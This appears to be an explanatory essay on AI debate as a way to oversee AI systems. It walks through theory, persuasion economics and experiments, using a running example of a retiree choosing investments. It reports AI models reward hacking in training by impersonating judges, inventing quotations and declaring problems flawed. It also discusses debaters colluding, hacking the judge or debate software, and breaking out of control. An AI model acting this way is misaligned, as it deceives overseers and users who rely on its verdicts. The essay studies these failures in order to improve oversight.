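Suppose the woman is judging a debate about where to keep her savings. One debater answers "bonds" and the other "shares". The bond debater says the woman might have to sell shares at a loss next spring to pay for the roof. The share debater replies that the roof will cost £8,000 and the woman has £12,000 in her current account. The bond debater points out that she has promised £9,000 of that to her grandson. The share debater has no answer, so the woman chooses bonds.

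A judge may change her mind after every statement in a debate, so her opinion halfway through is unreliable. If the last statement of a typical debate still changes the judge's mind, the debates are too short to trust. Designers can check for this by asking judges for their opinion at several points.

Neither debater has to defend a false answer. Both can say "bonds", in which case they compete to give the better reasons. A debater that switches answers partway through should lose, so it does best to open with an answer it can defend. It may say that the question is too hard to answer, but it has to win that argument too, because otherwise it could say so every time.

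The debates take place during training. Afterwards, the system can answer without a debate, because training has favoured answers that hold up when an opponent challenges them. People don't have time to judge every debate, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates for them.

Debate changes the incentive that made the leading question profitable. Suppose an honest statement wins half of all debates, while a misleading one wins 80% if the opponent fails to expose it and 30% if the opponent succeeds. If opponents expose a fraction s of misleading statements, the chance of winning with one is

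0.8(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.8 − 0.5s

Misleading the judge therefore benefits a debater only if opponents expose fewer than 60% of such statements. The hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one gives some reason to expect s to be high. Irving and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a photograph of a cat that the debaters can see and the judge can't. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The other debater has claimed that the animal is a dog, and says the green spot is a blade of grass. But grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green, and neither is. A lie has to fit the whole picture, so an opponent can refute it with a single detail that contradicts it.

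In the same way, one exposed falsehood should be enough to lose a debate. In human debating contests, judges instead penalise speakers for every argument they fail to answer, which rewards making many arguments quickly. An AI would be very good at that, since the systems that Hackenburg's team tested owed most of their persuasive advantage to how much they could write. Judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one falsehood, though. If the share debater makes a moving point about the grandson's future and a misleading one about fees, the woman may still side with it after its opponent exposes the misleading point.

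### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An opponent can also help a judge settle questions that are far too large for the judge to examine. Irving and colleagues explain this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

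To apply this to debate, the paper replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. By itself, H can answer only questions in P. If one debater can give it evidence, it can handle NP. With two debaters taking turns, the answer to question q is "yes" if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula is true if there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ the opponent makes, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, such that the judge finally says "yes". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas can express exactly the problems in PSPACE. So for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

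Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose a debater claims there are seven. The judge can't count them all but can add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime. The debater has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. They repeat this until one number remains, which the judge can test.

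| Range in dispute | Debater's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The two counts in each row have to add up to the total already claimed, so if that total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too. In the end, the debater has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. A debater who had started with six could have answered every challenge truthfully. The same procedure can settle a dispute about the more than 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ in only 100 rounds.

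Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy because people and trained AI systems don't meet its conditions. The judge has to make no mistakes, and the opponent has to know which half is wrong, and working that out might take an enormous amount of computation. In the savings example, a debate about how much risk the woman should take might also depend on whether she would rather miss some growth or lie awake worrying. Only she can answer that, and a leading question could distort her answer just as it could outside a debate.

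The halving procedure also fails for processes that involve chance. Suppose the share debater describes the next ten years of share prices month by month and makes every month good. If half of all months are good, the chance of 120 good months in a row is less than one in 10³⁶. But no single month is suspicious, so an opponent who may challenge only one has no grounds to object.

### Refuting an annotation

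Dialogic RL uses a smaller version of debate. Before deciding whether to accept an annotation, the user also reads the AI's attempt to refute it.

The deceptive annotation about plan B described the question as being only about how well the woman expected her shares to grow. In a good refutation, the opponent might write, "The formal question is about your life, including your worries and the roof, but this explanation mentions only your money." She can't read the formula, but she can compare the two descriptions with the scale she agreed to last week and ask the AI to justify the difference. If the annotation were honest, the opponent might object that it mentions the roof when the formula doesn't. The AI could answer that the agreed score counts everything that matters to her, including large bills.

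Because one AI writes both texts, it would know where to attack an annotation it knows is misleading. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier turns, so that in effect one agent argues with itself. This would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

But it also needs a reason to attack the annotation. If the AI gains whenever the woman accepts an annotation, training will favour weak refutations, which are worse than none because they suggest that somebody has looked for flaws. Training should therefore reward the refutation when she rejects the annotation, as in a zero-sum debate. Kosoy doesn't specify this reward in her informal account, but she notes that rebuttals make safety harder to prove, since an AI can't be certain that no rebuttal would change the user's answer.

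A refutation of this kind tests whether the annotation is accurate. The annotation that mentions the roof and the one that mentions holidays would both pass, even though they may draw different answers. To catch this, the second text would have to be allowed to include the objection that the wording favours one answer. It could show her the other wording.

### One-sided argument as selective evidence

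Kosoy became interested in refutation because her delegative scheme allowed one-sided explanations. She imagined that the human adviser would keep a diary and act on a complicated plan only after writing down the reasoning. The AI would have to justify its plans in the same diary, in terms the adviser could have used. This rule excludes strange texts that no person would write, but the diary could still contain every argument for shares and none against them.

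She later suggested that a Bayesian theory might justify debate. Each argument would be a piece of evidence, and a one-sided argument would be like showing someone only the evidence for one conclusion.

Suppose there are ten relevant facts about the woman's finances. Each has a two-thirds chance of favouring shares if shares suit her better, and a one-third chance if bonds do. She starts with no opinion, and the assistant tells her four facts that favour shares. If the assistant had picked them at random, each would double the odds that shares suit her better, taking them from even to 16 to 1, and she should be 94% confident in shares.

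But suppose the assistant looks through all ten facts and shows her four that favour shares whenever it can find them. It can do this 98% of the time if shares suit her and 44% if bonds do. The odds should then rise only to 0.98/0.44, or about 2.2 to 1, which makes her 69% confident. If an opponent shows her that the other six facts all favour bonds, the odds fall to 2⁴/2⁶, or 1 to 4, and her confidence in shares drops to 20%.

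All four of the assistant's facts were true, but the woman treated them as a random sample when the assistant had selected them. She could have corrected for this on her own if she had known how many facts there were and how the assistant chose them. With an opponent, she doesn't need to know either, as long as the opponent can find the missing facts and has an incentive to share them.

### When opposed interests bring out the truth

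The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, the parties can give a decision-maker only information that the decision-maker can verify. The paper finds that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what information exists, and what the parties want, may not need competition at all. If the woman knows that the assistant is trying to sell her some shares and could have shown her last year's returns, she can take their omission as a sign that the returns were bad.

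An unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker can't draw such conclusions, and competition generally doesn't make up for this. For example, two advisers on commission from different share funds would compete for the woman's money, but neither would gain by telling her about bonds. Competition can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to reveal whatever the other would like to hide. This supports using a zero-sum reward in debate.

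Competition can even reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it has more than a 50% chance of working for them. Each company discloses either who its own drug works for or nothing.

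| | Company 2 discloses nothing | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 discloses nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 discloses | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

The percentages are the shares of patients who buy from companies 1 and 2. Together, the companies would sell most if both disclosed, because the cautious patients would then start buying. But each does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, so neither discloses. If they worked together to maximise joint sales, patients would learn more.

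The result changes if each company can also disclose facts about its rival's drug. Each then gains by revealing who the other drug fails to help, and full disclosure is an equilibrium, meaning neither company can do better by changing its policy alone. The paper proves that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party can always produce alone any more informative outcome that all could produce together.

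A debater therefore needs access to the evidence behind its opponent's answer. The bond debater, for example, must be able to look up the fees of the fund that the share debater recommends. If only the share debater can see them, the woman is in much the same position as the drug companies' patients. The danger is greatest for facts about the assistant itself, such as how many wordings of a question it tried before choosing one.

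The model also assumes that the parties speak at the same time and that nobody can drown out the others with useless messages. But debaters take turns, and Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that a party may then keep quiet to avoid provoking further disclosures it doesn't want. Limiting the length of each statement makes it harder for one debater to drown out the other.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) analyses a more favourable setting, in which every party can investigate anything and then decide which of its verifiable findings to report. Competition tends to help here because one party can add information but can't take away what the others have revealed. Wu and Ye likewise found in a laboratory experiment (*Competition in Persuasion*) that two competing senders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than one sender did. But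 the direction of the effect depends on the setting, and *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies a single mechanism that leads senders to reveal more in some situations and less in others.

Kovařík and Carey applied this kind of analysis to AI debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). They evaluate a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. In their simplest model, the correct answer depends on facts about the world, and the debaters take turns revealing these facts to a judge who updates on each one. Even without lies, the debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall.

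A short debate can also fail when the facts matter only in combination. Suppose the right answer depends on whether an even or odd number of ten yes-or-no facts are true, and each is as likely to be true as false. Even after the debaters have truthfully revealed nine of the facts, the judge can do no better than a coin flip. Facts about a person's finances rarely combine in such an extreme way, but they do interact. Someone might cope with either a fall in share prices or a broken boiler, but could be ruined if both happened in the same month.

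### Flaws that neither debater can find

In these economic models, an opponent who benefits from revealing a fact can find it. Barnes and Christiano reported a problem with this assumption in *Debate update* (2020), after running practice debates between people. They found that a dishonest debater can build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still lose, because the rules require the debater to point to a false step.

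Factoring large numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The honest debater can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. If the judge doesn't understand the test, the debate has to proceed by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors. Neither debater knows where the factor is. The dishonest one doesn't need to, because it can just claim each time that neither half contains a factor. One of the halves does, but the honest debater can only guess which. There are about a thousand halvings, so its chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

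The judge can't fix this by believing a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument. The savings assistant could unintentionally produce an argument whose flaw is hard to find, such as a forecast built on a hundred assumptions that each look reasonable. An opponent who knows from experience that such forecasts are too optimistic may be unable to say which assumption is wrong.

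*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses part of the problem. In the original theorem, the honest debater could use unlimited computation. In the new protocol, a debater has to base its answer on a step-by-step procedure, which may call on human judgement, and write down every step. The opponent names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks it. The honest debater only has to carry out the procedure, which takes a polynomial number of steps, and it can win even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power. The judge makes only a few checks.

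The protocol also works for procedures that involve chance, which the original halving method could not handle, as long as small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer much. Its main assumption is that a manageable procedure exists and the honest debater can carry it out. This excludes the prime number above, since the procedure the judge understands would take far too long. It may also exclude much of what makes an AI useful. An assistant trained on the records of thousands of clients might correctly predict that the woman would regret plan B without having a series of steps it could write down.

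*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a form of debate that doesn't require finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

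Suppose the prover offers an argument with a hundred steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the argument has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the estimator doesn't have to accept the conclusion. In the original game, the prover was protected by not knowing where the flaw was. Here, it has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction to win, and it can't do this reliably because it knows no more about the flaw's location than the estimator does.

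But an honest prover with a hundred true steps could receive the same estimates. Each would be only one percentage point too low, which is hard to demonstrate, but together these errors would discredit a sound argument. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. Suppose five separate episodes suggest that the woman is cautious, and any three would be enough to establish it. If each has a 99% chance of being accurate and they are independent, the probability that at least three are accurate is about 99.999%. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before it is often unstable.

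### Influencing the judge instead of arguing

All of these protocols rely on a judge who responds to reasons. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. If the share debater tells the woman that she has always been sensible with money and so has nothing to fear, the opponent's reply may have to begin with something she doesn't want to hear. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including training judges, selecting good ones and taking a majority vote. A vote may help with a question about fund fees, but it helps much less with how much risk the woman can bear, which the other voters don't know.

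A more capable debater might manipulate the judge outright, for example by writing something that persuades a person to do dangerous things. The paper argues that one short sentence probably can't do this, and that if an attack takes many sentences, the opponent has time to point it out and win. The opponent can also warn the judge about a long answer before the judge has read it. The debaters reveal only small parts of such an answer, so a harmful passage can stay hidden while they argue about whether it is safe to read. This method would suit infohazards such as the detailed descriptions of the future that worry Kosoy.

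This defence works only if the warning arrives in time. It may also work less well against ordinary steering than against a spectacular attack. If the share debater uses the phrase "watch inflation eat away your savings", the opponent can object, but the woman has already imagined her savings shrinking. The effect may persist, as the false memories did in the experiment by Chan's team. A debate experiment could measure whether an immediate objection reduces such effects.

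Researchers have made a harsher criticism online. They argue that a system that plans ahead to win debates would, if it were capable enough, consider breaking out of its computer or hacking the judge as well as finding better arguments. The reward for winning does nothing to discourage breaking out or hacking. Others reply that an AI might look for clever things to say without searching every possible way to win, just as a person can try hard to win an argument about gun control without considering violence. In one exchange, a defender of debate put the chance of disaster in his own hopeful scenario at around 30%, and called that estimate very unstable. His critic thought destructive motives were more likely than not. Neither had evidence to settle the question, because it depends on what goals training produces.

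### Colluding debaters

Two debaters might also collude against the judge. The zero-sum reward is supposed to prevent this, because a debater that lets its opponent's lie pass loses the debate. Taking turns to win over many debates doesn't help them either, because each debater's losses cancel out its gains.

Irving and colleagues keep the game zero-sum because a designer has no independent way to recognise honesty. If both debaters were rewarded whenever both appeared honest, they could collect the reward by telling lies that agree with each other. They could also escape the zero-sum rule by hacking the software that runs the debate so that it always recorded a win for both. As with attacks on the judge, Irving and colleagues expect one debater to win by reporting the other's attempt, but they acknowledge that this safety is uneasy. If debaters stay honest only because they have never drifted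 far from honesty, nobody knows whether the game would correct a large and sudden change.

Debaters can also endanger the judge without colluding, if both want to gain control of the judge and differ only over who gets it. One critic compared debaters to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite ends of the three-point line, where a basket stands for taking over the world. Their shots may collide above the hoop and bounce off, but if both keep shooting, one is likely to go in eventually. Opposed interests bring out the truth when each debater gains by revealing what the other hides, but debaters who would both gain from a gullible judge have a reason to hide the same thing.

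### Whether debate can be safe without being competitive

An alignment method is competitive if the resulting AI is about as capable as one trained without it. Debate might not be competitive because a system has to learn both to find the answer and to argue. Irving and colleagues reply that looking for counter-arguments is often a good way to think, and that people may not want to rely on answers that no AI can explain. Researchers disagree about whether a weak debate system would only be less useful or also unsafe.

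One view is that safety and competitiveness can be treated separately. If a debate system isn't trying to harm anyone, its developers can test whether its answers are useful and improve it. They may have time to do this, because the leading developers could be months ahead of everyone else.

The other side replies that debate's safety depends entirely on the strength of the honest debater. Training relies on honest debaters to catch dishonest ones, so if honest play is weaker, dishonest play wins and training reinforces it. On this view, a debate system that isn't competitive is little better than a person trying to supervise a much smarter AI directly.

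The two sides are partly talking about different comparisons. Debate only works if the debaters are well matched with each other, which developers can arrange by using the same model for both. They don't have to match an unrelated AI at another company. Using one model makes the debaters equally able, but it doesn't make both sides of a question equally easy to argue, as obfuscated arguments show. So the second side is right that honest answers must be able to win the debate, but that doesn't mean a debate system is dangerous whenever some other AI is more capable.

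### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has set out what someone would have to show before relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

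The argument requires four claims to be true: the AI has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means that it is mostly honest, it doesn't become much less honest once it is in use, and its setting can tolerate some errors. The researchers present the argument as a sketch because several of these claims depend on unsolved problems.

To support the claim that the AI plays the debate game well, developers would need some guarantee that training explored enough strategies. Otherwise, the AI might never have tried the arguments that expose a certain kind of lie, or might have withheld them. The claim that good play implies honesty depends on theory such as prover-estimator debate, which requires stable arguments, and on judges who make few systematic mistakes.

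The sketch relies on continued training to keep the AI honest during use. Irving and colleagues had warned that once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to spot lies because neither gets any practice. One of them can then start lying again and win for a while. Keeping older versions of the debaters as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

The argument allows for some errors, which limits how far it applies to the savings assistant. A company can repeat an experiment if one of a thousand results looks wrong, and a small rate of dishonesty may do little damage to a research programme. But the woman decides only once whether to hand £200,000 to an insurer. If she is persuaded by one of the few answers that debate failed to correct, she may not get her money back, even though the other answers were honest.

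## What experiments on debate have found

The theory of debate assumes that opponents spot bad arguments and that judges respond to good ones. To see how often this happens, researchers stage debates on questions whose answers they know, have people or AI models judge them, and count the right verdicts. Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know which answer it has.

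Consultancy is the experimental setup closest to a savings assistant that argues for shares whether or not they suit the retired woman. It also resembles ordinary AI use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

### What a consultancy score can hide

Suppose a judge believes a consultant with probability t when it has the right answer and with probability w when it has the wrong one. If both cases are equally common, the judge's accuracy is

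½t + ½(1 − w)

If consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes them 90% of the time is right 50% of the time. A judge who ignores them and tosses a coin gets the same score, even though the first judge is very easy to mislead and the second can't be misled. For manipulation, the figure that matters most is w, the chance that a judge believes a consultant who argues for the wrong answer, rather than t, the chance that a judge believes one who argues for the right answer. If bonds suit the woman and her assistant always argues for shares, her chance of choosing wrongly is w, however large t is.

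Julian Michael, who led one of the early studies, says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Part of debate's advantage in that experiment may have come from using a credulous judge that was unusually easy for a lone consultant to exploit.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) raise another objection in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have given can make consultancy artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it reached. This resembles an honest assistant that is sometimes mistaken, while consultancy with an assigned answer is closer to an assistant whose training rewards it for selling shares whether or not they are a good investment.

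Debate also gives the judge a second opinion, which might help even if the debaters never replied to each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore includes a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge receives independent answers and reasoning from two consultants and decides which is right.

### Early experiments with pictures and stories

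Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a picture, and the debaters, who could see all of it, chose which pixels to reveal. The judge identified pictures more accurately from the pixels they chose than from random pixels. Every pixel was real, so a debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show, as the savings assistant did when it picked four true facts in favour of shares.

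Researchers have since repeated the test with a consultant for comparison and a judge that sees four of a picture's 36 squares. When the judge had learned only from randomly chosen squares, more powerful consultants found misleading squares, and the accuracy of their answers fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures. The accuracy of debaters' answers changed much less. But when the judge had practised on squares chosen to persuade it, debate did no better than consultancy. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which a decision-maker who knows what an interested party is trying to do may not need a competing party.

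Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review later experiments that tested people on reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not improve people's accuracy on difficult questions about a text. But Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that this was true of skilled human debaters but not of GPT-4.

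Michael's 2023 study also contains some of the most direct evidence about manipulation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The judge depended on the consultant for quotations from the story, and nobody else could supply the missing ones.

Khan and colleagues (2024) superseded the disappointing result for GPT-4 by showing that debates between language models could help weaker judges, both people and models. Judges became more accurate as the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, measured by how often they won. This is encouraging for the use of opposing persuaders, but it doesn't show how the debaters persuaded the judges, since quoting the decisive passage and sounding more authoritative can both raise a debater's win rate.

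Khan's experiment again hid the story from the judge. Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, included mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help. The earlier gains may therefore have come mainly from showing the judge relevant passages rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

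These studies mostly used debaters that had not been trained to debate. Anthropic (2023) had described how to train both the debaters and the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about stories. They first trained a calibrated judge, one that is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. This dealt with the credulity that had spoiled the earlier comparison. According to Michael's talk, debate was the only procedure in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. But the judge was still a model that couldn't see the story, and the experimenters still told each debater which answer to defend. Experiments in 2026 have dropped the hidden story and the assigned answers but kept the model judge.

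### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges often have an opinion before the debate begins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate led to significantly more accurate judgements, and judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most, improving by 15.2%. Debate therefore helped most when the judge's general outlook was already right. A woman who wrongly believes that shares are always safe might gain less from hearing an opponent than one who only has a few details wrong.

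Carro's team examined prior beliefs more closely in five experiments with 507 human judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who wrongly thinks these aircraft never flew commercially is more likely to believe the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half the judges started with the right general belief about their subject, and the other half with the wrong one.

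Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, defended the statements for three turns each, in at most 100 words per turn. No text was hidden from the judge. In the consultancy condition, one copy defended an assigned statement and the judge could ask that copy questions. The last row of the table combines several people's verdicts on the same debate, giving more weight to those who were more confident.

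| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in the second row is statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine of the 16 points. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and about 80 judged consultancies. With groups of that size, the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance. The weighted vote gives stronger evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, since 65.3% is well above 50%.

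The more interesting result for manipulation is that consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. After a debate, by contrast, confidence was a useful sign that a judge was right. Among judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. But among those who reported at least 85, this rose only to 75%, so a quarter of the most confident judges were wrong even after hearing both sides.

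Two other weaknesses of the experiment are that no subject experts checked the statements and that the debaters had no training in persuading these judges. The final score in the third row of the table was not significantly above chance, so it does not establish that what people learn in a debate carries over to related questions.

### When the judge is a weaker model

In debate training, AI judges would give most of the verdicts. Carro's team had several models judge the same debates, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

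The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, to start from a true or false general belief. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. Debate raised accuracy slightly, from 91% to 93%, when the belief was true and lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Having two sides to choose from apparently let the judge find support for what it already believed. An opponent can therefore make a judge both harder to manipulate and harder to correct. The instruction may have exaggerated this effect, because it asked the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind for good reasons.

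Adding more judges didn't reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer gave it up only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, a judge that alone held the wrong answer was more likely to give it up than one that alone held the right answer. Similarly, a developer who asked several copies of one model whether a question was leading could get the same mistaken answer from all of them.

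Elasky and colleagues suggest why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their debates, a proposer first writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a judge that can see the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy in five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

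Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The first share is close to w, so this result is more directly relevant to manipulation than overall accuracy is.

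Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In the two failed pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked much less after reading its criticism. They took its disagreement as evidence in itself, and summarised it instead of testing it. This explanation is promising but not established, because it rests on only five pairings.

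The same condition matters for the refutations in Dialogic RL. The woman can check an objection that compares an explanation with the scale she agreed to last week. If the objection depends on a detail of the formula, she has to trust the AI, and by this account a second opinion she can't check may add little. But Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism produced almost all of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, which is encouraging for a design that shows the user one explanation and one refutation.

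*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how such results change as models improve, using debate and three other games in which one model oversees another. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while the performance of the models trying to mislead them stayed roughly constant. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games for the same gap in ability between overseer and overseen. The success rate of every method fell as the overseen system became stronger relative to its overseer. The study assumes that both debaters try to beat each other, so it can't show what colluding debaters would do.

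### Training models to win debates

The 2018 proposal presented debate as a training method, and the most relevant recent experiment tests it as one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and his team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed throughout.

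One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution. Another, Bob, criticised it, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times. If Alice won six votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In this debate training, the researchers used the right answers only to measure progress. They also trained one version without Bob and another rewarded for matching the right answers, which served as an approximate upper limit on performance.

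| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

By this measure, the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without it, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With it, the verdicts stayed related to the truth and her accuracy stayed high for much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

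Without Bob, Alice learned plainly manipulative techniques. She inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. These results bear on the dispute over the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose model had mostly lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. Alice had the full problem and could often solve it, yet she still learned to mislead the judge. This time the judge was an AI, so the result doesn't establish that people would be misled by the same techniques.

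Adding Bob removed most of these habits from Alice's solutions, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. But without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew very long, and he won almost every debate whether or not Alice was right. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance but kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues believe that players trained through debate will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

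They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations and falsely claim that Alice had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and her solutions more accurate, but she also began using bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob. Judged by accuracy alone, the debate would have looked like a success, even though both sides were using manipulation.

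A smaller experiment by another team found a similar split on easier mathematics. The critic learned to call a solution correct in its first statement and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions kept improving. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants a mathematics model and will discard the critic. It would be a serious fault in a system where the user reads the debate, because the critic's last statement would shape the user's beliefs.

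Telling the critic to be honest made no difference after training. One prompt in the DeepMind experiment told Bob that his primary duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions, but he ended up behaving just as he did with a prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice. Training had a better effect on Alice, who learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers and solved the problems instead. The researchers describe this as a mild test, because a bad instruction is easier to overcome than a harmful goal that a model has already learned.

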